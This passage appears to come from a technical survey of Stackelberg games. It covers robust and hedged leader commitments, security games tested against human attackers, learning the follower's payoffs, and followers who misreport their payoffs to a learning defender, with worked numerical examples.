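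Some followers, such as those still learning, make mistakes that are small on average but occasionally large. If the follower loses an average of r per round by not best-responding, and the leader gives its desired response a margin of s, the follower can choose something else in at most a fraction r/s of the rounds. A larger margin lowers the leader's payoff in every round but allows fewer deviations, and the best compromise is a margin proportional to √r. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) accordingly gives a bound in which the leader's shortfall is proportional to √r rather than r. In the two-by-two game with r = 0.01, the best margin is 0.2. The follower can then deviate in at most 5% of rounds, and the leader earns at least 2.4 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.3 on average.

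### Uncertain probabilities

Distributionally robust commitment is a compromise between planning for the worst error, which may give up too much payoff if that error is unlikely, and assigning a probability to each possible follower type, which depends on those probabilities being right. The leader considers a set of probability distributions over the follower's payoffs and maximises its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. Sinha cites Ananthanarayanan and Kroer (2022) for applying this approach to uncertainty about the follower's payoffs.

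Suppose the follower's payoff at (a, c) is either 1 or 1.1, and the leader knows only that 1.1 has a probability of at most 10%. The worst distribution gives 1.1 a probability of exactly 10%, so the even mixture earns 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.3 in expectation. Committing to a with probability 1/2.1 earns 2.476 in both cases, so it is the better choice. If the leader knew the probability was at most 1%, the even mixture would earn at least 2.48 in expectation and would be slightly better.

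## Losses measured in experiments and what hedged commitments recover

The theoretical bounds on a leader's loss hold for every game with a given inducibility gap, so the loss in any one game can be much smaller. Researchers have measured this loss in patrol games, simulated computer networks and experiments in which people play the attacker. They have also measured how much a leader recovers by hedging, or choosing a commitment that does reasonably well in a range of possible games.

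### Uncertain payoffs in a game tree

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) studies a leader in a game tree who knows the follower's payoffs only roughly. At each leaf z, the follower's payoff lies between L(z) and U(z), independently of the other leaves. The leader chooses the commitment that gives it the highest worst-case payoff. The worst case for a commitment is the follower payoffs within these intervals whose best response hurts the leader most.

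In the entry game, the follower gets 1 from staying out and expects 2 − 3q from entering, where q is the probability of a price war. Suppose each follower payoff may be up to 0.1 higher or lower than the leader thinks. Staying out is then worth at least 0.9 and entering at most 2.1 − 3q, so the follower stays out despite any such error if q is at least 0.4. The leader still earns 2, because it never has to carry out the stronger threat. Hedging usually lowers the leader's payoff in games where the leader must act on its commitment.

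To find such commitments, Kroer and colleagues extend the mixed-integer program by Bošanský and Čermák. The new program calculates two values for each follower action, one with all payoffs at their upper limits and one with all payoffs at their lower limits. An action remains possible if its upper value is greater than the lower value of every other action at the same information set. The program then gives the leader the lowest payoff that any combination of possible actions produces. Its size grows with the game tree at the same rate as that of the program without uncertainty.

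This calculation can be too cautious when the follower moves more than once. Suppose the follower can leave, which is worth between 0.95 and 1.05, or continue and choose between b, worth between 0 and 2, and c, worth between 0.5 and 0.9. Continuing is a best response only if b is worth at least 0.95, and the follower then prefers b to c. But the program checks the two decisions separately, so it allows the follower to continue because b might be worth 2, and then to choose c because b might be worth 0. If c is the worst outcome for the leader, the program counts a loss that no payoffs in the intervals could cause. Kroer and colleagues overlook this case in their proof that the program is exact. In such trees, the program gives a lower bound on what the leader can guarantee.

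### A patrol game with the wrong payoffs

The main experiment uses a five-step version of the search game, in which two patrols try to catch a follower crossing a graph. The follower gets 5, 10 or 3, depending on which of three exits it reaches. If a patrol catches it, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 0. Kroer and colleagues computed commitments for these payoffs with intervals of different sizes. They then changed the value of each exit by up to 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, let the follower best-respond to the new values, and recorded the leader's lowest payoff.

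| Interval size | Largest error covered | Leader expects at least | Worst result, changes up to 1 | Worst result, changes up to 2 | Worst result, changes up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.834 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
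| 40 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Without a hedge, the leader expects V(G) = 0.842 but may get only 0.474, a shortfall of 0.368 or 44%. The loss reaches this size with changes of up to 1 and does not grow with larger ones. We would expect this if the SSE commitment leaves the follower nearly indifferent between routes, so that a modest change makes it switch.

An interval of size 4 guarantees the leader 0.667 under all the changes in the experiment, which is 0.175 less than V(G). If the original payoffs are right, the leader loses at most 0.175 by hedging, since it may then earn more than the worst case.

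Hedging generally helps the leader, but the commitment for an interval of size 2 is an exception. The interval covers errors of up to 1 in either direction, and within that range the leader gets the 0.688 it expected. When errors reach 2, the same commitment earns only 0.417, less than the 0.474 the leader would get without hedging. The worst-case guarantee holds only for errors within the intervals, so a leader who underestimates its uncertainty can do worse than one who ignores it.

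Kroer and colleagues don't report V(G′), the best payoff available to a leader who knew the changed values. For changes of up to 1, it must be at least 0.688, because the hedged commitment always earns at least that much. When the unhedged commitment earns 0.474, the leader therefore loses at least 0.214 by keeping the old commitment, and the change in the game's value accounts for at most 0.154 of the shortfall. Most of the shortfall comes from the leader's wrong beliefs rather than from a worse game.

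Protection also takes more computing time. With five steps, the robust program took 24 to 64 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the 2015 program. With six steps, it took about 7 to 27 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes.

### Followers who look only a few moves ahead

A follower may also know its payoffs but fail to look far enough ahead. Kroer and colleagues study followers who look only one or two steps ahead and judge the resulting positions with an evaluation function, as a chess program does. These followers don't always best-respond, so the leader can earn more than V(G) if it can predict their mistakes.

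The experiments use two small zero-sum poker games. The follower evaluates each position as its value in a Nash equilibrium plus random noise. The leader knows each evaluation only to within an interval. The table lists the leader's worst-case payoffs when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Game and lookahead | Interval 0.01 | Interval 0.1 | Interval 0.5 | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
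| Four-card game, one step | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Four-card game, two steps | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kuhn poker, one step | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

In three-card Kuhn poker, the first player loses 1/18, or about 0.06, per hand against a perfect opponent. With wide intervals, the leader can guarantee no better than this result. Narrow intervals barely reduce the leader's gain against a follower who looks one step ahead, but in the four-card game, an interval of 0.1 removes almost the entire gain against a follower who looks two steps ahead. The follower's larger mistakes are easier to exploit safely. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the leader in the four-card game is still guaranteed 1.33 at the widest interval against a follower with one-step lookahead.

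### Intervals and regret in security games

Intervals are easier to handle in security games because the attacker makes only one choice. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) models a defender who knows an interval for each of the attacker's payoffs. For a given coverage, each target then has a lowest and a highest possible value to the attacker. Let R be the largest of the lowest values, which the attacker can get for certain. The potential attack set contains every target whose highest value is at least R, since any of these might be the attacker's best choice. The defender chooses the coverage that maximises its lowest payoff over this set.

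In the game with one guard and targets A and B, the attacker's estimated payoff is 5 from A and 3 from B when the target is uncovered. Suppose each of these payoffs may be 0.2 higher or lower. If the guard covers A with probability c, A is worth at most 5.2(1 − c) to the attacker and B at least 2.8c. A leaves the potential attack set when c exceeds 0.65, so the defender can secure a payoff of about −0.65. At the SSE coverage of 0.625, both targets are in the set, and the defender may get −1.875. If the attacker's payoffs are exactly as estimated, the hedge gives the defender about 0.025 less than the SSE does.

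If the possible error is w instead of 0.2, the required coverage is (5 + w)/8. When w exceeds 5/3, this coverage gives the defender a lower payoff than the maximin strategy, which covers A with probability 5/6 and yields −0.83 whichever target is attacked. The defender is then better off ignoring the attacker's payoffs.

For larger games, Kiekintveld and colleagues guess a payoff for the defender and check whether the available guards can guarantee it. Each target needs enough coverage either to give the defender at least that payoff if it is attacked or to remove it from the potential attack set, and the algorithm picks whichever option needs less coverage. It tries each target in turn as the one that determines R, and repeats the check with higher or lower guesses to narrow down the best payoff. It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that a mixed-integer program needed for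 games with 300.

Kiekintveld and colleagues tested the hedge on 200 random games. If the attacker had exactly the payoffs that the defender estimated, the hedged coverage earned slightly less than the SSE coverage. If the payoffs could vary within the intervals, the hedged coverage guaranteed more. In a second test, the attacker's payoffs followed known probability distributions, and a defender who treated their averages as exact did poorly throughout. The interval method did about as well as algorithms designed for distributions, but this result uses the best of eight interval widths tried in each setting. A defender who had to choose the width in advance might do less well.

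Planning for the worst payoff can also lead the defender to put its resources where they do little good. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one guard and three targets, in which the attacker's payoff may be anywhere from 0 to 10 at an uncovered target and from −4 to 0 at a covered one.

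| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Maximin coverage | Minimax regret coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0.22 |

The maximin strategy keeps the guard at target 1, where even a failed attack harms the defender. This guarantees the defender at least −6, but −6 is all it gets if the attacker is interested in target 2. A defender who knew the attacker's payoffs could then guard target 2 all the time and get 5.

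This difference of 11 is the strategy's maximum regret. Regret is the loss from the old commitment, V(G′) − W, or the gap between what the defender earns and what it could have earned if it had known the attacker's payoffs. The minimax regret strategy makes the maximum regret as small as possible, and in the example it reduces it to 6.2. Its worst payoff, from an attack on target 1, is −6.66, only 0.66 below the maximin guarantee.

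Minimax regret is harder to compute because the defender must compare its coverage with the best coverage for every possible set of attacker payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues start with a sample of these comparisons and repeatedly add the one where their current solution has the highest regret. This method took about 10 minutes on games with 50 targets.

The better criterion depends on what the defender wants to avoid. Maximin guarantees a minimum payoff, and minimax regret limits how much better an informed defender could have done. In this example, a defender who can't survive a payoff below −6 should choose the maximin strategy, whatever its regret.

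### People as attackers

Real attackers may make mistakes that follow a pattern, and they don't choose their payoffs from an interval to hurt the defender. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, had 218 people play the attacker in 2,960 games based on security at Los Angeles airport, and varied how much of the defender's strategy the participants could observe. Their new method, COBRA, protects the defender against any reply within ε of the attacker's best one, as a robust Stackelberg equilibrium does. It also allows for anchoring, the tendency of people with little information to treat all outcomes as about equally likely.

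The version with both features earned the defender significantly more than the SSE commitment from DOBSS, the program then in use at the airport. In some settings, even spreading the guards evenly or playing the maximin strategy did better than the DOBSS commitment. The experiments compared the commitments' average payoffs against real people, so they don't measure how far each one fell below V(G).

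COBRA protects the defender only up to a fixed limit. In the game with targets A and B and ε = 0.5, it covers A with a probability of about 0.69. An attacker who accepts a loss slightly larger than 0.5 can still hit A and cost the defender 1.56, compared with 0.69 at B. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, instead used a model in which mistakes become gradually less likely as they become more costly. In this model, called quantal response, the attacker chooses target t with probability

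q_t = exp(λU_t) / Σ_s exp(λU_s),

where U_t is its expected payoff from t and λ measures how precisely it chooses. An attacker with λ = 0 picks targets at random, and as λ grows its choice approaches a best response. Their algorithm, BRQR, computes the best commitment against such an attacker, and it became the leading method for human opponents.

Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, returned to worst-case planning in 2012 with an algorithm called MATCH. It doesn't predict the attacker's mistakes but limits what each one can cost. If a mistake costs the attacker some amount, it may cost the defender at most β times as much. In the game with targets A and B, the required coverage of A is

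c = (5 + 5β) / (6 + 8β).

The coverage is 5/6 when β = 0, which is the maximin strategy, and it approaches the SSE coverage of 5/8 as β grows. When β = 1 it is 5/7, or about 0.71. At this coverage, an attacker who hits A instead of B loses 0.71, and so does the defender.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH and BRQR in 8,823 games with 363 online workers, who attacked one of eight gates protected by three guards. The participants saw the probability of a guard at each gate and all the payoffs, and earned money according to their results. In 100 new sets of payoffs, the defender earned significantly more with MATCH in 42 and with BRQR in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. MATCH used β = 1 without tuning.

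The quantal-response model also described the participants badly, and its predicted distribution of attacks failed a statistical test in 83 of the 100 sets of payoffs. Pita and colleagues then estimated λ separately for 15 of the sets and got values from 0.01 to 1.39, so an estimate from one setting may not suit another. Even against the model with these new values, MATCH did significantly better in 8 of the 15 sets and never significantly worse. But they had picked the 15 from the 42 sets that MATCH had won, so the retest can't show how the two methods compare in general.

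The ranking changed again a year later, when *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) replaced the attacker's expected payoff in the quantal response formula with a weighted sum of three numbers that participants could see: the probability of a guard, the reward for success and the penalty for failure. People rarely multiply probabilities by payoffs in their heads, and a weighted sum may be closer to how they decide. With weights estimated from 33 participants, the model's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of the 100 earlier sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

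A commitment based on this model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 new sets of payoffs and significantly worse in one. When Nguyen and colleagues improved MATCH by tuning β and using the weighted sum for the attacker's losses, the advantage shrank to five wins and three losses. They chose the 22 sets to make the methods recommend different coverage, so the differences would probably be smaller in typical games.

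Their experiment with 27 serving and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit is the closest test of whether expert attackers behave as the SSE assumes. The model-based commitment, which used weights estimated from online workers, earned more than the DOBSS commitment in all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly more in 19. The experts chose more precisely than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but they were still far from best-responding. At λ = 0.91, a target worth 1 more to the attacker is about 2.5 times as likely to be attacked, in games where payoffs ran from −10 to 10. Against MATCH, the model-based commitment won six times and lost three, so the experiments with experts give a clear reason to hedge but only a weak reason to prefer either the model-based commitment or MATCH.

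### Slightly random attackers and exact ties

These experiments show that the SSE commitment does badly against people but don't isolate the reason. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, attribute much of the loss to ties. In their model, a defender protects a computer network by placing a decoy on one node, and an attacker who knows the placement probabilities but not the decoy's location picks a node to attack. They compare the SSE with a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the best commitment against a quantal-response attacker.

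Let T be the set of targets that are tied under an SSE commitment, and let D_t be the defender's expected payoff if the attacker chooses target t. The SSE value is the largest D_t in T. A quantal-response attacker gives equal probability to targets with equal expected payoffs, whatever λ is, and almost never chooses a target outside T when λ is large. The defender's payoff therefore approaches the average of D_t over T, which is lower than the SSE value by

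Δ = max_t D_t − (1/|T|) Σ_t D_t.

This gap is zero only if all the tied targets are equally good for the defender. An attacker with a very large λ almost always chooses a best response, but it doesn't break ties in the defender's favour.

In the game with targets A and B, a quantal-response attacker breaks the tie by choosing each target half the time. The SSE commitment therefore earns −1.25, the average of −0.625 and −1.875, for every finite λ, but a defender who knows λ can do much better.

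| λ | Best coverage of A | Defender expects | SSE commitment earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | −0.80 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.83 | −1.25 |
| 5 | 0.71 | −0.73 | −1.25 |
| 50 | 0.64 | −0.64 | −1.25 |
| best response, favourable ties | 0.625 | −0.625 | −0.625 |

As the attacker's precision λ grows, the best coverage moves towards the tie, and the defender's payoff approaches V(G). Rahman and colleagues prove this for every finite game where the leader can get arbitrarily close to V(G) with commitments that have a unique best response. The required margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so the defender needs a larger shift against a careless attacker than against a precise one.

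A nearly random attacker can leave the defender above the SSE value, as in the first row. If the attacker ignores its payoffs, the guard can stay at A all the time. Half of the attacks then fail, and the defender loses only 1 on each of the others. A best-responding attacker would always attack B, so the same coverage would earn −1. V(G) is therefore an upper bound only when the follower best-responds. In this game, the defender does worst against an attacker with a λ of about 1, which avoids most guarded targets but chooses too erratically for the defender to steer it without a large loss.

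The same pattern appeared in an eight-node network, where the SSE value was −48.94. The best commitment's payoff fell from −47.34 at λ = 0.1 to −51.19 at λ = 0.5, then rose to within 0.02 of the SSE value at λ = 500.

The loss from ties varied greatly in a 16-node network where some nodes were copies of the same server or gateway. Rahman and colleagues built the payoffs from two versions of a standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

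| Scoring system | Tied targets | SSE value | SSE commitment earns against a quantal-response attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | 5 | −76.92 | about −77.4 |
| Version 2 | 9 | −63.09 | about −80 |

With version 3, the tied targets are almost equally bad for the defender, so it loses only half a point from the tie. With version 2, the defender's payoffs at the tied targets range from −63.1 to −91.7, and it loses about 17 points. A defender therefore needs to know how much the tied targets differ, which it can calculate before the attacker moves.

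Rahman and colleagues also tested defenders who misjudge λ. They combined six assumed values with six true values in each of four games, and the quantal commitment earned more than the SSE commitment in all 144 cases. In the 36 cases on the 16-node network with version 3, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.49 points, on payoffs of about −77. The gains of 46% to 175% that they highlight come from a separate test, in which they varied the payoffs and costs of the 16-node game in 25 ways.

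Such percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. A gain of 0.49 on a payoff of −77.45 is 0.6%. Adding 76.45 to all of the defender's payoffs would change no decision, but the same gain would then be 49%. It is better to compare the gap in points with the spread of the payoffs.

The commitment computed for λ = 2 also did well against some attackers who didn't follow the quantal-response model. It beat the SSE commitment against 12 of 18 simulated attackers, including some whose errors followed a normal distribution. Against an attacker who chose the near-optimal target that was worst for the defender, it earned up to 1.08 points more. Against attackers who usually or always chose the SSE's predicted target, it earned 0.12 to 0.24 points less than the SSE commitment.

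All of these attackers are simulated. Both networks use the same eight vulnerabilities, so the study is a single case rather than a sample of security problems. The values of λ come from experiments with people, where payoffs ran from −10 to 10. In the network games the attacker's payoffs reach about 100, so an attacker with the same λ picks its best option far more consistently than the participants did. Rahman and colleagues did not run MATCH on their networks or test a simpler remedy, the SSE commitment with a small safety margin.

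They also state that the SSE is unique. Its value is unique, but the commitment is not always, as An and colleagues show with an example of two guards and three targets. When a game has several SSE commitments, the measured advantage of a hedge depends partly on which one the researchers compare it with.

### What hedging costs

The studies use different payoff scales, so the most useful comparison is between how much the leader loses by hedging when its model is right and how much hedging recovers when the model is wrong.

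| Game | Hedge | Cost if the model is right | Saving in the worst case tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step patrol | Follower's payoffs off by up to 2 | at most 0.175 of 0.842 | 0.193 |
| Targets A and B | Attacker's payoffs off by up to 0.2 | 0.025 on −0.625 | 1.225 |
| 16-node network, version 3 | Quantal response with λ = 2 | 0.12 to 0.24 on about −77 | 1.08 |

In the patrol game, suppose the payoffs are either exactly right or wrong in the way that hurts the unhedged leader most. The unhedged commitment then earns more on average unless the probability of being wrong is fairly high, perhaps as high as 48%. In the game with targets A and B, the hedged commitment earns more on average if that probability is above 2%. The thresholds differ because the leader in the game with targets A and B only has to move away from a tie, while the leader in the patrol game has to prepare for errors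 that change which exit the follower wants to reach.

In the patrol game, the guaranteed payoff falls as the defender prepares for larger errors. Preparing for errors of 0.05 lowers it by 1%, from 0.842 to 0.834, while preparing for errors of 2 lowers it by 21%. In the experiments with people, even the intelligence experts did not best-respond, and the defender earned more from a hedge than from the SSE commitment in every set of payoffs.

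## When the leader must learn the follower's payoffs

A leader who plays the same game many times can start without any estimate of the follower's payoffs and learn from how the follower responds. Researchers judge such a leader by its regret against the SSE value. If u_t is the leader's expected payoff in round t, its regret after T rounds is

R_T = T × V(G) − Σ_t u_t,

where G is the true game. Each round adds the difference between the best payoff available in that game and what the leader's current commitment earns. If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. If it grows linearly, the leader keeps losing a fixed amount. A leader who always plays a in the two-by-two game earns 1 instead of 2.5 in every round, so its regret is 1.5T.

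### Learning from best responses

Suppose the follower's payoff at (a, c) in the two-by-two game is 1.1, so it switches from d to c when the leader's probability of playing a reaches about 0.476. The leader doesn't know this payoff, but it sees the follower's best response in each round, so it can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. It commits to 0.5 and sees c, then to 0.25 and sees d, then to 0.375 and sees d. After ten rounds it knows the switching point to within 0.001. The leader loses at most 2 in each search round, and at most 0.001 in each later round if it plays the lower end of the remaining interval. Over 1,000 rounds its regret is at most 21, compared with 1,976 for a leader who sticks to the even mixture.

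In 2009, Letchford and co-authors extended the method of learning from best responses so that it covers general games. When the leader has more than two actions, it has to find the flat boundaries between best-response regions, and its line searches may miss a small region. Each region can also have many corners, with an upper bound of 184,756 when each player has ten actions. Peng and co-authors proved in 2019 that the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of leader actions in the worst case. According to *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024), the algorithm by Peng and co-authors assumes that the leader controls how the follower breaks ties and that the follower's payoffs have no special coincidences. The 2024 paper offers an algorithm without these assumptions.

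Learning is much easier in security games. The algorithm of Peng and co-authors needed a number of queries proportional to n³ for n targets, and Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, reduced this to roughly n. Earlier algorithms searched for the best coverage separately for each target the attacker might choose. Haghtalab and colleagues show that all these searches have the same solution if the defender never wastes coverage. In the game with targets A and B, for example, the linear programs for both targets give a coverage of 5/8 for A.

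### Noisy payoffs and unknown types

Learning is harder when payoffs are noisy. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* that a gap exists between the exact SSE value and the value any algorithm can guarantee from finitely many noisy samples.

Suppose the leader has one action and the follower gets 0.500 from one reply and 0.501 from the other. The leader gets 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Distinguishing two averages that differ by 0.001 takes on the order of a million samples, and until then the learner can't tell whether V(G) is 0 or 1. It can therefore only aim for the payoff it gets when the follower picks the reply that is worst for the leader among those within sampling error of the follower's best. This payoff is similar to the robust value R(δ). Bai and colleagues give algorithms that reach the SSE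 value up to the gap between that value and this worst-case payoff.

The leader may also face followers of several types without knowing their payoffs or how common each type is. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, show that the leader's regret depends on what it sees after each round. If it sees only the follower's action, its regret can be exponential in L, the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. For any algorithm, there is a game with a fixed small number of actions and types in which the regret is on the order of 2^(2L) after about 2^(2L) rounds, or about 2⁶⁴ rounds with 32-bit payoffs.

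The proof uses a large family of games, each with its own tiny region of commitments where every follower type gives the reply that benefits the leader. Outside these regions, the leader sees the same responses in every game. A wrong guess therefore rules out one region, but the leader can't infer from it which way to move, as it could in a binary search.

If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, the regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of leader actions is fixed. The algorithm works in stages, each with an error tolerance ε:

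1. The leader plays about 1/ε² rounds to estimate how common each type is, and ignores types that are rarer than about ε.
2. It learns the best-response regions of the remaining types, repeating each commitment until the type it is studying appears.
3. It discards all commitments that are clearly worse than the best one by more than a multiple of ε, halves ε, and starts again.

A stage thus lasts about 1/ε² rounds and adds about ε of regret per round, or about 1/ε over the stage. By round T, ε has fallen to about 1/√T, so the total regret is about √T.

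No algorithm can improve on this rate, even if the leader knows every type's payoffs. For example, in the game with targets A and B and two attacker types, it is best to cover A with probability 5/8 if the second type has a probability below 1/6, and with probability 5/6 otherwise. If the true probability differs from 1/6 by x, the defender loses 1.25x per round by choosing wrongly and needs on the order of 1/x² rounds to notice. When x is about 1/√T, the defender may choose wrongly in all T rounds and lose about √T.

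Bollini and colleagues assume that some optimal commitment lies in a region with positive volume. This excludes cases like action e in the extended two-by-two game, which is a best response to only one commitment.

### When the follower is learning too

So far, the follower has known its own payoffs. In *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024) study two players, such as a recommender system and its user, who both learn from noisy payoffs. The leader picks a row, the follower sees it and picks a column, and each observes only its own payoff. Donahue et al. prove that, for any pair of algorithms, there is a game in which at least one player has linear regret against its SSE payoff.

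Their proof compares two games that differ in one number, where δ is very small.

| | b₁ | b₂ in game 1 | b₂ in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.6, δ | 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 2δ |
| **a₂** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In game 1, the follower answers a₁ with b₁, so the leader chooses a₁ and earns 0.6. In game 2, the follower answers a₁ with b₂, so the leader does better by choosing a₂, which gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6. If δ is about 1/√T, the players can't reliably tell the games apart within T rounds.

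Suppose they play a₁ in a fraction x of the rounds in both games. The leader then loses at least 0.1(1 − x) per round in game 1, and the follower loses about 0.6x per round in game 2. Whatever x is, one of these losses is at least about 0.086. The follower is nearly indifferent between the columns after a₁, but its choice changes the leader's payoff by 0.4.

The result depends on the follower seeing which row the leader plays. If it saw only the leader's probabilities, the leader could play a₂ a tenth of the time. Column b₁ would then be better for the follower by about 0.02 in both games, and the leader would earn 0.59. The bound is also a worst case for a given number of rounds. If δ is fixed and T grows, the follower eventually learns its best response. Donahue and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Haghtalab and co-authors in which the leader reaches the SSE value in the limit against a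 follower who best-responds to well-calibrated forecasts.

For a fixed number of rounds, Donahue and colleagues propose a lower benchmark that tolerates small mistakes. Let B_ε(a) be the set of follower actions within ε of the best reply to row a. The leader's γ-tolerant benchmark is

min over ε ≤ γ of [ max_a min { v_L(a, b) : b in B_ε(a) } + ε ],

where v_L is the leader's average payoff. (Strictly, the outer minimum is an infimum.) The first term is what the leader can guarantee when the follower's mistakes cost it at most ε. Adding ε prevents the benchmark from falling very far to excuse large mistakes. The follower's benchmark similarly allows for rows that might look nearly optimal to the leader.

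| | Leader's SSE payoff | Leader's tolerant benchmark | Follower's SSE payoff | Follower's tolerant benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 0.6 | 0.5 + δ | δ | δ |
| **Game 2** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3δ |

Playing a₂ with b₁ now meets every benchmark, up to δ. The players still need suitable algorithms. Suppose each tries its actions equally often and then settles on the one that earned most, in a game with these payoffs:

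| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| **a₂** | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

While the follower is still trying both columns, a₁ earns the leader 0.4 on average and a₂ earns 0.45. A leader that settles too early chooses a₂ and gets 0.5 per round instead of 0.6, and the follower gets 0.3 instead of 0.4.

The leader can avoid this by ignoring its observations until the follower has mostly finished exploring. Both players' regret against the tolerant benchmarks then grows as T^(2/3), and no pair of algorithms can guarantee a lower rate. The rate improves to √T if the benchmark is even weaker, or if outcomes that are nearly equal for one player are also nearly equal for the other.

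### Followers who pretend to have other payoffs

A follower who knows that the leader is learning can respond as if its payoffs were different. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target. The attacker gets 3 from target A and 1 from target B if they are unguarded, and nothing from a guarded target.

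The SSE covers A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The attacker hits A and gets 0.75, and the defender gets −0.25. If the attacker instead behaves as if A were worth only 1, the defender learns to cover both targets equally. The attacker still hits A, which is a best response under the pretended payoffs, and now gets 1.5, while the defender gets −0.5.

The defender has solved a game with false attacker payoffs. It earns exactly that game's SSE value, so its regret is zero when calculated from the payoffs it has learned, but its regret against the true SSE value is 0.25 in every round. It can't detect the deception, because the attacker answers every commitment as an attacker with the false payoffs would.

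Gan and colleagues prove that in security games where any resource can cover any target, it is always optimal for the attacker to make the defender learn its own maximin strategy. The defender could have computed that strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends this to all finite games. A follower can make the leader learn a commitment x and a response j as an SSE if and only if u_L(x, j) is at least the leader's maximin value. The follower can't push the leader any lower, because the leader could commit to the maximin strategy instead. To hold the leader to this value, the follower threatens to answer other commitments with the actions that are worst for the leader. Some patterns of threats aren't best responses under any payoff matrix, but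 Birmpas and colleagues show how to construct a suitable matrix in polynomial time for every pair (x, j) that meets the condition.

In the two-by-two game, the follower gets 0.5 in the SSE but could get 1 from (a, c) or (b, d). If the follower acts as if c were always better, the leader commits to a and earns 1. If the follower plays d only when the leader commits to b for certain, the leader earns 2.

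| Game | V(G) | Leader's payoff when deceived | Follower's payoff if honest | Follower's payoff if deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard and two targets, equal losses | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Targets A and B from earlier sections | −0.625 | −0.83 | 1.875 | 2.5 |
| Two-by-two game | 2.5 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The defender can respond by committing to a policy, a rule for how it will act on each set of payoffs it might learn. In the example by Gan and colleagues, it could cover A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.49 if it learns that both targets are worth 1. An attacker who keeps pretending must then attack B, where it gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

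Reducing the coverage of B whatever the defender learns would hurt the defender against an honest attacker. Covering A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.24 would send the attack to B and raise the defender's loss from 0.25 to 0.76. The rule also has to deal with smaller lies. An attacker who falsely claims that A is worth 2 gets 1 if the defender covers A with probability 2/3 and lets the attack fall there. The defender could prevent this by steering everyone who seems to value A at 2 towards B, but that would raise its loss from 0.33 to 0.67 against attackers who do value A at 2.

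Gan and colleagues therefore rate a policy by the lowest ratio, over all attacker types, of the defender's payoff to the SSE value the defender would get if the attacker were honest. They first shift the payoffs so that none is negative, and the ratios depend on this shift. For a finite list of types, they find the best policy in polynomial time, and no type has a reason to lie under it. In general Stackelberg games, the same problem is NP-hard.

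If the possible types are unknown, they suggest choosing at random among the targets tied under the learned strategy, giving higher probability to those that are better for the defender, as in quantal response. This makes it harder for a deceptive attacker to count on a particular target, while an honest attacker is indifferent between the tied targets.

In experiments with random attacker types, deception usually reduced the defender's utility only slightly. When the experiments always included a type whose payoffs made the game zero-sum, attackers of other types could imitate it, and a defender who ignored deception lost a lot of utility. The best policy sometimes recovered almost the full SSE value, and the random policy usually did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best policy.

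### Followers who discount the future

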